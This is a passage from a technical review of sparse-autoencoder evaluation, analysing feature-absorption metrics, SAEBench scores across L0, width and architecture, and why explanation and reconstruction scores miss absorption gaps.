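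Suppose an invented word's activation has a projection of 10 on the probe, with 2 supplied by the main latents and 6 by other latents. The absorption score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$, but the absorption rate does not count this word because a main latent fired. The remaining 2 is reconstruction error, which the score does not include. The table compares this word with two others that also have a projection of 10. The comparison assumes that a latent's effect under ablation follows its contribution.

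| Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Absorption score | Counted in the absorption rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 | No, a main latent fired |
| 0 | 6, all from one latent | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 6, with 2 from each of three latents | 1 | No, no latent has a clear lead |

The two measures therefore suit different purposes. For a latent used as a detector, whether it fires at all matters most, and Chanin and colleagues prefer the strict requirement that the main latents not fire for this use. They think a measure that includes partial cases may be better for estimating the overall level of absorption in an SAE. They also sketched a compromise that counts a word as absorbed if other latents' share of the projection is above one threshold and the main latents' share is no higher than a second. With thresholds of, say, 50% and 25%, the first word in the table would count, because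 the shares are 60% and 20%. This gives a yes-or-no result without an ablation, but nobody has a principled way to set the thresholds.

Both measures weight every word in the vocabulary equally, so they don't directly measure how often a latent will fail on ordinary text. According to the $\delta$ proof, absorbing a parent saves more when the child is common. If trained SAEs follow this pattern, common words are absorbed more often than rare ones, and the share of running text affected is larger than the vocabulary average.

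The direction of the scale can also confuse readers. Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the absorption score so that higher is better, as in their other charts. A caption in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes higher absorption scores as better, but *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) marks lower values as better on the same benchmark.

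### Filters that filter little

SAEBench's published settings effectively turn off three of the metric's filters. The minimum share ($\tau_{\text{pa}}$) is 0, the minimum cosine similarity ($\tau_{\text{ps}}$) is −1, which is the lowest possible value, and the maximum number of latents ($A_{\max}$) is the size of the dictionary. The only remaining requirement is that a latent's contribution be positive, so any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe counts as absorbing the concept.

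In a space of a few thousand dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02. Suppose the main latents supply 9.5 of a projection of 10, so there is almost no absorption. Sixty unrelated latents are active too, each at a strength of 10, half with a similarity of 0.02 to the probe and half with −0.02. Their contributions cancel out, but the score includes only the positive ones, which add up to $30 \times 10 \times 0.02 = 6$. The word gets a score of $6/(6 + 9.5)$, or about 0.39. The absorption rate's cosine threshold of 0.025 would have excluded all sixty latents.

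Real SAEs evidently do better than this invented case. Gupte and colleagues report average scores of about 0.07 for Gemma Scope SAEs on layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that chance usually contributes much less. But chance could still account for a difference of only a few hundredths between two SAEs. A simple check would be to calculate the same score for random directions.

The second condition also creates a jump in the score. If the main latents supply 9.9 of a projection of 10 and others supply 3, the score is 0.23. If the main latents supply 10.1 instead, the score is 0. An SAE whose main latents slightly overshoot the projection can therefore get a better score than one whose main latents fall just short.

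The score provides values for late layers, where the absorption rate can't. For layers 18 to 25, Gupte and colleagues report an average score of 0.12 and a value of 0.14 for SAEBench's second output, "full absorption". These values are hard to reconcile with the published formula. If full absorption means that every main latent is inactive, each fully absorbed word should have a score of 1, provided that another latent contributes. The average score then can't be lower than the share of fully absorbed words. The two outputs must use different conditions or be averaged differently, so readers shouldn't treat one as a subset of the other.

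SAEBench also warns that the evaluation is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters. Gupte and colleagues left out Pythia-70m because it had too few detectable first-letter features. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160m, which they attribute to weaker representations of spelling and other labelled concepts. In a small model, a low score may mean that there is nothing to absorb.

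### What happens when splits count as main latents

Both measures depend on which latents count as main ones. For the absorption rate, a word is a candidate only if every main latent misses it, so adding a main latent can shrink the list of candidate words but never lengthen it. In the absorption score, the new main latent's contribution moves from $A$ to $M$. For the invented word, the main latents contribute 2 and the others contribute 6. If 4 of those 6 come from a latent that the splitting count accepts as a split, $M$ becomes 6 and $A$ becomes 2. The score then drops from 0.75 to 0.25, although the SAE is the same.

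This is reasonable for a harmless split such as the one in "L". But it means that an SAE can have low absorption partly because it has split its concepts, so a comparison needs the splitting count alongside the absorption figure. (It also gives anyone who selects SAEs by absorption alone a reason to prefer split ones.)

The 2025 study by Gupte and colleagues shows how far the outputs can diverge. They removed half of the weights from Gemma 2 2B's attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of processing unit in each layer) and compared SAEs on layer 12 of the resulting model. One SAE came from Gemma Scope, which had trained it on the original model, and the researchers trained the other from scratch on the reduced model. These are their results for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and for the output of the MLP block:

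| | Absorption score | Full absorption | Main latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, Gemma Scope SAE | 0.106 | 0.102 | 1.154 |
| Residual stream, retrained SAE | 0.355 | 0.001 | 2.385 |
| MLP output, Gemma Scope SAE | 0.345 | 0.041 | 1.269 |
| MLP output, retrained SAE | 0.409 | 0.001 | 1.154 |

On the residual stream, the retrained SAE has more than three times as much absorption as the Gemma Scope SAE by one measure, but about a hundredth as much by the other, full absorption. Splitting could explain part of this, because with more than two main latents per letter, it's less likely that all of them are inactive. But on the MLP output, the retrained SAE has fewer main latents than the Gemma Scope SAE and still shows almost no full absorption, so something else must be involved. The main latents may fire weakly on nearly every word while many other latents supply the rest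 of the signal. A paper that reported only one of the two measures could favor either SAE, depending on which measure it used.

In the same results, absorption scores vary widely between letters. For the Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream, their standard deviation is 0.103, about as large as their mean. If the 26 letters are treated as a sample of concepts, the mean has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two SAEs letter by letter removes some of this variation, but an average over 26 related concepts is still limited evidence for a general claim about a dictionary.

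### Concepts beyond spelling

A measure that works well for first letters could work badly for everything else. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, by Jakub Dvořák (2026), an individual researcher, is the most direct test of this so far. He first reproduced absorption for first letters in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a broadly similar amount for last letters. He then looked at capitalisation, which a program can also determine from the token but which doesn't concern any particular letter.

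Dvořák used the ablation measure and a projection measure, which counts a word as absorbed if a single latent other than the main one dominates the contributions to the probe's direction by a factor of three. He calls this the SAEBench standard, but the absorption score described above doesn't require one latent to dominate, so his test is more a test of switching from ablation to projection than of the score itself.

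The projection measure gave an absorption rate of 0.12 for capitalisation on 130 words (confidence interval 0.077 to 0.191), compared with 0.03 for a random direction (0.014 to 0.081). The two intervals overlap slightly. The same measure gave 0.53 for first letters. The ablation measure found no absorption of capitalisation in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

Gemma 2 9B identified capitalised words with an accuracy of 0.91, so an inability to do the task doesn't explain the zeros. The ablation measure was also able to detect absorption at that layer, since it found a rate of 0.045 for spelling. When Dvořák worsened the spelling prompts until accuracy fell to about 0.9, the absorption rate was still between 0.017 and 0.035.

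Dvořák concludes that the projection measure over-reports for a concept like capitalisation, which an SAE may spread over many latents. That is plausible, but the ablation measure requires one dominant latent, so it would also give zero if several latents shared the absorbed direction. A zero shows that the model doesn't rely on a single substitute for the main latent, but the main latent may still have gaps. The evidence is also thin, as he acknowledges. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough words for a proper test, and all of the SAEs come from one model family and one training method.

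The ablation measure depends partly on how well the prompt elicits the task. With the same dictionary throughout, it rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as first-letter accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, while the projection measure stayed at about 0.60. A difference in absorption rates between two language models could therefore come from their spelling ability instead of their SAEs.

A measure that needed no labels would not depend on spelling. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* describes an attempt to build one for Gemma 2 2B. If the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", removing it should affect some of the same later computations as removing the general "starts with S" latent, but the two should never fire on the same token. The researchers searched for pairs of latents with this pattern, using a second SAE at a later layer to measure the effects.

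The method didn't work in practice. Pairs of latents with similar effects were not reliably cases of absorption, and convincing examples appeared at both ends of the similarity scale. Some pairs that had seemed never to fire together did so once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Others couldn't fire together for reasons unrelated to absorption. For example, latents for the tokens "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects but can't fire on the same token. The method would also fail in principle if the second SAE had absorbed the same features.

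Another option is to keep the labels but drop the probe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples, and treats it as detected if some latent, or group of latents that fire together, covers essentially all of them. One can count the missed examples for any concept with labelled data, using only the labels and activations. But without a probe, one can't check that the language model itself represents the concept on those examples. A missed example alone also doesn't show that another latent has taken over, so this approach measures poor recall from any cause, not absorption specifically.

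Synthetic data could provide the calibration that real models can't. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has a standard dataset with 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees in which a child can occur only with its parent. Researchers can match each latent to a feature and calculate its precision and recall exactly. In his audit, Chanin used this dataset to test whether several SAEBench measures follow the true quality of an SAE. One of them, spurious correlation removal, was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. He left out absorption because it is meant to diagnose a specific failure, not to measure general quality. The same data could be used to test the absorption score directly, by comparing it with the actual share of inputs on which a parent feature is present, its latent is inactive and a child's latent supplies the parent's direction.

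## Which scores improve and which worsen as L0 falls?

Absorption and splitting increase as L0 falls, while several other scores improve or barely change. Most of the evidence comes from two large collections of SAEs. Gemma Scope has SAEs at several values of L0 for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench differ in L0, width and architecture but share the same training data.

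### First letters in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues tested all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that were trained on the model's residual stream. For each letter, they used the latent that best matched the letter's probe as a classifier for that letter.

As L0 fell, precision rose and recall fell. At low L0, the latent rarely fired on words with a different first letter, but it missed many words it should have fired on. At high L0, it fired on most of the right words and also on many wrong ones. F1 can hide this difference. A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 has an F1 of 0.74, and so does one with those values reversed. The first misses 40% of the words it should fire on, while 40% of the words the second fires on are wrong.

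Averaged over letters, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. F1 peaks where misses and false alarms balance, so absorption can still occur at these L0s. No SAE matched the linear probe at any L0.

Chanin and colleagues caution against reading an optimal L0 from these averages, because the best value differs by letter. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while others did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. A possible reason, based on the $\delta$ proof, is that absorbing Z improves sparsity only slightly because few common words start with it.

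Absorption explains only part of the low recall at low L0. The test uses one latent per letter, so a harmless split into capitals and lowercase also reduces recall. The splitting count rises as L0 falls. The absorption rate, which excludes such harmless splits, was also higher in sparser SAEs, and higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. It showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17 but varied widely between letters.

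In the letter-editing experiment, the best L0 was about 75 to 150, higher than the L0 at which F1 peaked for the same early layers. Absorption could explain the difference, because it would block some edits and is less common at higher L0. The 16,000-latent SAEs also did better than the wider ones.

### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160m, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a text collection, in the same order. Designs with a sparsity penalty can miss their target L0, and the L0 values in the suite reach about 1,000.

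The suite covers seven architectures. Four are the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs described earlier. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and P-anneal SAEs start with an L1 penalty that gradually becomes more like an L0 penalty. The seventh, Matryoshka BatchTopK, is the only hierarchical one and has its own section below. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs with every combination present.

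Each SAE gets eight scores. Reconstruction appears as "loss recovered", on a scale from 0 (no better than setting the activation to zero) to 1 (as good as the original activation). The explanation score, 1-sparse probing and the absorption score work as described earlier. The other four test what happens when someone changes the latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned from only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researchers set the 20 latents most relevant to gender to zero. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that this achieves.
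- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the 20 latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, to zero. The score is how much more accuracy falls for that class than for the others.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
- Unlearning forces latents associated with hazardous biology to negative values and measures how far accuracy on such questions falls while unrelated knowledge stays intact.

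Karvonen and colleagues present their results mainly as plots, but a partial replication gives exact values. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues retrained four of the seven architectures with SAEBench's code on different web text and ran the same tests to study how much training data an SAE needs. The table shows the directions Karvonen and colleagues report beside the replication's values for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 500 million tokens. Higher is better for every score except absorption.

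| Score | Reported effect of lower L0 | ReLU, L0 1,290 | ReLU, L0 271 | ReLU, L0 84 | BatchTopK, L0 160 | BatchTopK, L0 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Worse | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| Explanation score | Often better | 0.712 | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.800 | 0.821 |
| Absorption score | Worse (higher) | 0.053 | 0.209 | 0.274 | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 1-sparse probing | Sometimes best at moderate L0 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
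| SCR | Sometimes best at moderate L0 | 0.268 | 0.283 | 0.207 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| TPP | Worse | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | Worse | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.484 | 0.619 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | No general direction given | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.065 |

The explanation score and absorption have the most regular trends. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs at six penalty strengths for each width, and both scores rose at every step towards lower L0. The explanation score starts low, however. In SAEBench, the judge sees 14 passages per latent, 10 random and 4 from the latent's activating examples. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge who always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time, and the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 1,290 scores almost exactly 71%.

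The loose filters in the absorption score probably don't explain why it rises as L0 falls, because they should inflate the score most at high L0, where more unrelated latents are active. Splitting lowers the score and is more common at low L0, so it also makes the measured rise smaller. Absorption may therefore increase more steeply than the score does.

As L0 falls by a factor of 15, loss recovered changes little in absolute terms, but the part of the loss that the ReLU SAE does not recover grows about sevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.036.

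Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that TPP and RAVEL scores tended to be best at an L0 above 400, far outside the range of 20 to 200 that most researchers use. They hypothesize that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, so changing one concept disturbs the others. This fits the account of composition and absorption given earlier. But they usually found the best scores for SCR, a metric closely related to TPP, at an L0 between 20 and 200.

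The sparse probing accuracy of the ReLU SAEs stays between 0.796 and 0.808 across all six values of L0. That range is well within the noise that Chanin's audit found, so it shows no trend. The gap between the two BatchTopK SAEs is large enough to be reliable, and the one with the lower L0 scores higher. Across the ReLU SAEs, absorption rises fivefold without affecting the probing score. One reason is that the probing tasks concern whole passages, such as a biography or a product review, and average each latent's activation over all tokens. A latent can therefore fail to activate on some words it should cover and still identify the passage.

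For the ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents, probing accuracy peaks at a moderate L0, rising from 0.807 at an L0 of 1,924 to 0.819 at 378, then falling to 0.776 at 107. *Sparse but Wrong* offers the explanation that an SAE mixes features when L0 is too low or too high, and that the L0 that best avoids both problems coincides with the peak in sparse probing. But its estimate of the right L0 for this layer is several times the L0 at which first-letter latents had their best F1 in the early layers of Gemma Scope, so the location of the peak depends on the concepts tested.

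RAVEL's decline is much larger than the variation between random seeds. The ReLU SAEs in the table lose 0.157 on RAVEL. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained with five random seeds on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, after rescaling the activations. For one group of those SAEs, the standard deviation was 0.009 for RAVEL and 0.004 for 1-sparse probing, which was averaged over 113 tasks instead of SAEBench's 35.

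### What can improve while absorption worsens

Lowering L0 within one architecture worsens reconstruction but often improves the explanation score. Sparsity itself also counts as a gain, because SAEs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction against L0. Halving the BatchTopK SAE's L0 from 160 to 80 therefore looks like a good trade by these measures, since loss recovered falls by only 0.005 and the SAE becomes easier to explain. But its absorption score also nearly quadruples, which neither the plot nor the explanation score shows.

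A new architecture can also score better by reconstructing more accurately at the same L0, but this improvement has no fixed relation to absorption. In the first version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that the field's move from ReLU to JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which reconstruct better, had significantly worsened absorption. After they changed how they trained their ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result was due to many dead latents, which never fire. Dead latents can't absorb anything, so an SAE can have little absorption because much of its dictionary is unused.

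The replication agrees with the corrected result. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 80, BatchTopK recovers more of the loss than ReLU (0.987 vs. 0.964) and has about a third of the absorption (0.093 vs. 0.274). JumpReLU recovers as much of the loss as BatchTopK and has an absorption score of 0.135.

In other comparisons, the two scores conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs but consistently have more absorption. *SynthSAEBench* compared five designs on data whose true features are known, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds for each value. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, explained the most variance. But their latents matched the true features poorly and did badly in probing.

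### Separating width from L0

Studies of wide SAEs can confuse the effect of width with that of L0, because the same penalty coefficient gives different L0s at different widths. In the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained, a coefficient of 0.02 gave an L0 of 564 with 16,000 latents and 804 with 65,000. Comparing SAEs at a fixed coefficient would therefore compare a wide SAE with a sparser narrow one, and would understate how much absorption increases with width.

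Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionary widths by averaging scores over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss-recovered and explanation scores generally rose. Absorption worsened in every architecture, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most of the other architectures. They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, trained on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. TPP also declined with width in these SAEs.

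In the flat architectures, SCR scores tended to fall as dictionaries got wider, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents set to zero from 5 to 500. Setting 20 latents to zero should have less effect in a wider dictionary because it removes a smaller share of the latents, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting or absorption spreads each concept over too many latents.

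BatchTopK makes it easy to separate the two effects because the researcher sets L0 directly. The next table gives the values Ghosh and colleagues report for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Score | L0 160, 16,000 latents | L0 160, 65,000 latents | L0 80, 16,000 latents | L0 80, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Explanation score | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
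| Absorption score | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.250 |
| 1-sparse probing | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.765 | 0.731 |
| SCR | 0.328 | 0.202 | 0.354 | 0.261 |
| TPP | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| RAVEL | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.573 | 0.584 |

At the higher L0, quadrupling the width roughly triples absorption. Halving L0 in the narrower dictionary nearly quadruples it. Doing both raises it tenfold, so the effects nearly multiply. JumpReLU shows a similar pattern, with an absorption score of 0.048 in the narrower SAE at the higher L0, 0.128 with the greater width, 0.135 with the lower L0, and 0.271 with both. This interaction is plausible because a wider SAE has more latents that can act as child latents, and a lower L0 increases the pressure to absorb. However, each value comes from a single training run, so the exact factors are uncertain.

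The first and last columns show how easily someone could choose the worse dictionary for detecting a general concept. The wide SAE with an L0 of 80 uses half as many active latents as the narrow one with an L0 of 160. It recovers almost the same share of the loss (0.990 compared with 0.992), and its explanation score is 0.03 higher. But its absorption score is 0.250, compared with 0.025 for the narrow SAE.

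RAVEL changes much more with L0 than with width. SCR changes more with width in this table, falling by 0.09 to 0.13 as width increases but rising slightly when L0 is halved.

The replication provides little evidence that wider dictionaries are easier to explain. At a matched L0, the explanation score rose with width in only one of four comparisons, from 0.821 to 0.831 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 80. It fell by about 0.01 to 0.02 in the other three. Karvonen and colleagues tested more architectures and a wider range of widths, so their finding of a general increase is stronger evidence, but width seems to have a smaller effect than L0.

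Training length is another possible confounder. Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training time and that the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained for much longer than their own. In the replication, the BatchTopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 had an absorption score of 0.101 when trained on 5 million tokens, 0.117 on 50 million and 0.250 on 500 million. Not every configuration followed this pattern, but a difference in absorption between two published collections still can't be attributed to L0 or architecture unless their training was comparable.

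### Other language models

Most of these results concern Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with L1 penalties on both models, and TopK SAEs on Llama as well. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma Scope, but they didn't vary L0 systematically in these two models.

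For Pythia-160m, Karvonen and colleagues found the usual reconstruction trends, but the scores that rely on labelled concepts did not follow the Gemma pattern. Ghosh and colleagues used layer 6 of that model instead of layer 8 and still found more absorption at lower L0. In ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, the absorption score rose from 0.085 at an L0 of 1,145 to 0.440 at an L0 of 163. Over the same range, the explanation score rose only from 0.713 to 0.727, whereas it rose by 0.137 in the corresponding Gemma SAEs. In the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs of that width, the explanation score was slightly lower at the lower L0.

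The TPP trend reversed, and the score doubled from 0.016 to 0.032 as the L0 of the ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents fell from 1,550 to 408. SCR was not meaningful for some SAEs. It was −0.184 for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 125 and −0.308 for one with an L0 of 205, which means removing the latents for the spurious cue made the classifier worse. The absorption scores for Pythia may also be unreliable because the model is so small.

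Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, is both newer and larger than the models in the original suite. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on its layer 17. These are their results for the three least sparse ReLU SAEs, each trained on 500 million tokens:

| Score | L0 2,004 | L0 1,355 | L0 788 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Explanation score | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
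| Absorption score | 0.266 | 0.301 | 0.409 |
| 1-sparse probing | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SCR | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| TPP | 0.066 | 0.101 | 0.109 |

Loss recovered, explanation scores and absorption all move in the same direction as in Gemma. TPP again rises as L0 falls, so the higher TPP scores at high L0 in Gemma can't be treated as a general rule, and Pythia's small size can't fully explain the reversal there. However, all three SAEs have a much higher L0 than researchers normally choose. Their results show that absorption is already increasing well before an SAE becomes sparse by ordinary standards, but not how steeply it increases as L0 falls from 200 to 20.

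## Why do reconstruction and explanation scores miss the damage?

An explanation score tests a latent mainly on text where it fires, so the test seldom includes cases where the latent should fire but doesn't. Reconstruction scores depend only on the combined output of all active latents, which absorption can leave unchanged.

### Fourteen passages per latent

SAEBench computes the explanation score in two stages, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents that aren't dead and record where they fire in 2 million tokens of text, split into 128-token contexts. For each latent, the judge reads passages with the firing tokens marked, some chosen for having the highest activations and others sampled in proportion to activation strength. It then writes a description, such as "words that start with S".

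In the second stage, the judge uses this description to classify 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two contain the latent's highest activations, two come from a sample weighted by activation strength, and ten are random text. The latent's score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly, and the SAE's score is the average over latents. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test from the "detection" score in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

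The four chosen passages can expose false alarms. If the latent for "starts with S" also fired on numbers, some of the four might contain numbers and no S word, and the judge would answer "no" and lose a point. But all four come from places where the latent fires, so an S word that it misses can enter the test only through the ten random passages.

That rarely happens. Suppose the words that other latents have absorbed make up one token in 20,000. Ten passages of 128 tokens contain 1,280 tokens, so the chance that at least one is an absorbed word is

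$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1280} \approx 0.06.$$

In the other 94% of tests, the judge never sees a case that the latent misses.

Even when an absorbed word appears, another word can mask the latent's failure to fire on it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes detection scoring as a test in which the judge predicts whether any token in an example activates the latent. If a passage contains both "short" and "seven", and the latent fires only on "seven", the judge's "yes" still counts as correct. For a latent that fires on one token in 20, the chance that none of the other 127 tokens in the passage activates it is about 0.15%, if tokens are independent. The failure to fire on the absorbed word would then affect roughly one test in 10,000. Masking matters much less for rare concepts. If the latent fires on one token in 1,000, there is an 88%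 chance that none of the other tokens activates it.

An exposed gap also lowers the score only slightly. One wrong answer in 14 lowers the latent's score by 0.07, so with a 6% chance of exposure and no masking, the expected loss is less than 0.005. The SAE's score would fall by the same amount if all 1,000 latents had such a gap. In Chanin's audit, explanation scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Without masking, every latent would have to miss about one token in 5,700 to lower the SAE's score by that much.

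A related test, fuzzing, avoids the masking. The judge sees one highlighted token and predicts whether the latent fires on it. But highlighting one random token in each of ten random passages would have only a 0.05% chance of hitting an absorbed word.

Accuracy on random text barely falls when the errors concern something rare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows this with an idealised neuron that matches a concept perfectly. When half of the concept's labels are missing, accuracy falls by 0.25 if the neuron is active on about half of the inputs, by 0.005 if it is active on one in 100, and by 0.0005 if it is active on one in 1,000. SAEBench counters this by including more passages that activate the latent than random text would contain. This makes the test much better at finding false alarms, but finding gaps would require extra passages in which the concept is present and the latent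 is inactive. Selecting those passages requires labels or some other independent knowledge of the concept.

The absorbing latent also passes the test. A judge told that latent 1085 responds to "short" can predict its activations almost perfectly. The latent's decoder direction contains the absorbed "starts with S" component, but the explanation score depends only on activations, so it would be the same if the decoder direction were random.

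Anthropic's interpretability team described another test with this design on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. The "sort eval" tests how well the examples that activate a latent most strongly predict other examples that would activate it. The team also noted that SAEs contain clusters of latents that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. Splitting and absorption would both produce such clusters, and each latent in a cluster could score well on its own examples.

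### Why narrow latents score better

A general latent's description has to cover varied cases. This is easy for punctuation, but a latent for legal language fires on many different words, some of them weakly, and a short description won't predict all of them. If several narrow latents replace it, each description has to cover only one kind of case, and a single-word latent can be described by that word. The SAE's explanation score is an average over latents, so more single-word latents raise it, even if no latent represents the general concept any more.

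The random passages are also easier to score for narrow latents. The average firing rate of a latent is L0 divided by the width, so with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 320, the average latent fires on 2% of tokens. If firings were independent, a latent with this rate would not fire at all in 8% of random 128-token passages, compared with 53% at an L0 of 80 and 86% at an L0 of 20. The true shares are probably higher, because most latents fire less often than the average and in clusters. A passage in which the latent never fires is usually easy, because the description doesn't fit anything in it, while a passage in which it fires weakly on one token is hard. Lowering L0 replaces hard passages with easy ones, which can raise the score without any latent matching a feature better.

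An SAE can score well even when the language model it is trained on has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models had similar explanation and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that an untrained network's activations still identify the input token, and a latent for a particular token is easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on explanation scores.

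Researchers also can't check explanation scores against known features, as they can with probing. Chanin left them out of his tests on synthetic data because the judge needs natural language, and synthetic features have no meaning to describe. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the scoring pipeline along four dimensions on two language models and found that the scores don't reflect only stable properties of the latents. A difference between scores published in two papers may therefore come from how each team ran the test.

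### Explanation scores that test recall

To find gaps, researchers need new examples of what a latent supposedly represents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a latent, ten with the highest activations and five from a weighted sample, and asked it to write ten new texts with the same property. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

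Tian and colleagues give the model no description of the latent, so a poor description can't cause a low result. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general. One would expect this for a latent with gaps, since "words that start with S" covers more than latent 6510 does.

In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a million latents and an L0 of 107, 1,347 latents had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. So about 6% of the latents with high explanation scores failed on at least half of the new examples. The correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

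Most of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent still resembled what it appeared to represent. Human annotators checked this for latents with high explanation scores, comparing each text with the latent's real activating passages without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real passages, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

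Sensitivity also worsens under the same conditions as absorption. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a fixed width, it was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. (The paper calls a higher L0 "higher sparsity", the reverse of the usual meaning.) Tian and colleagues still found both trends after controlling for how often latents fire. The trends also appeared, with more noise, in the SAEBench collection, where sensitivity fell with width in all seven architectures.

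This makes sensitivity the best available complement to the explanation score for concepts without labels, but it isn't a measure of absorption, because a latent can be insensitive for other reasons. Small gaps in what a latent fires on are also still hard to find. If absorbed words make up a thousandth of the words that start with S, ten new texts with one target word each have about a 1% chance of including an absorbed word. The test misses almost all splitting, because a latent for commas needs to fire only on new examples of commas. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the text around the token was cut short. In the SAE with a million latents, this removed 79% of the sample, so the 6% figure applies to fairly common latents that depend on little context.

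### Reconstruction can improve when latents get worse

In the $\delta$ proof, full absorption lowers L0 without adding error, so the absorbed dictionary looks strictly better on a sparsity–reconstruction curve. Splitting can have an even larger effect. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every possible input its own latent, which would provide no insight into the model.

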